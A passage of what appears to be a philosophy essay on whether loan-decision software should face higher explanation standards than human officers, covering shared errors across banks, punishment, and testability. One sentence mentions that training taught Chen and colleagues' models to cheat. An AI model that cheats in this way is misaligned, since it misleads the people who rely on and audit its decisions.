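A program can decide about millions of people, but that alone doesn't justify demanding more explanation from it than from a person whose decisions affect as many. Zerilli and colleagues point out that a supreme court's ruling also binds millions, and argue that we should ask more of anyone whose decisions matter that much.

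But copies of a program also share mistakes more than people do. Suppose that each of three banks wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. If their loan officers make mistakes independently, the chance that all three refuse Rosa is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the banks use the same software and give it the same data, all three will make the same mistake, and the chance is one in ten. Real loan officers share some prejudices, so the true figure for people is somewhere in between. Still, Rosa can often escape one officer's odd opinion by going to another bank, which doesn't help if the banks share a program. However, engineers who find the program's mistake can correct every copy at once.

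Another argument for a higher standard is that we can't punish a program. Zerilli and colleagues answer that punishment exists to counteract bad motives, which programs don't have. But training can teach a program to cheat, as it did with Chen and colleagues' models, and the companies that run programs have human motives. Rosa's bank would rather cite her debts than her address, and it holds the model, the records and the means to test them. The bank can investigate Martin if he gives a doubtful explanation, but if the bank gives one about its own software, Rosa needs an auditor or a court to make it hand over the evidence.

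Testing a machine is also easier and less intrusive than testing a person. The bank can rerun Rosa's application a thousand times overnight, but it can't do the same with Martin, and it has no right to search his thoughts. In a footnote, Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest that people's right to privacy might justify asking more of machines. Frankfurter protected officials from questions partly because answering them would damage their work, but a bank can test a copy of its software while the original keeps approving loans.
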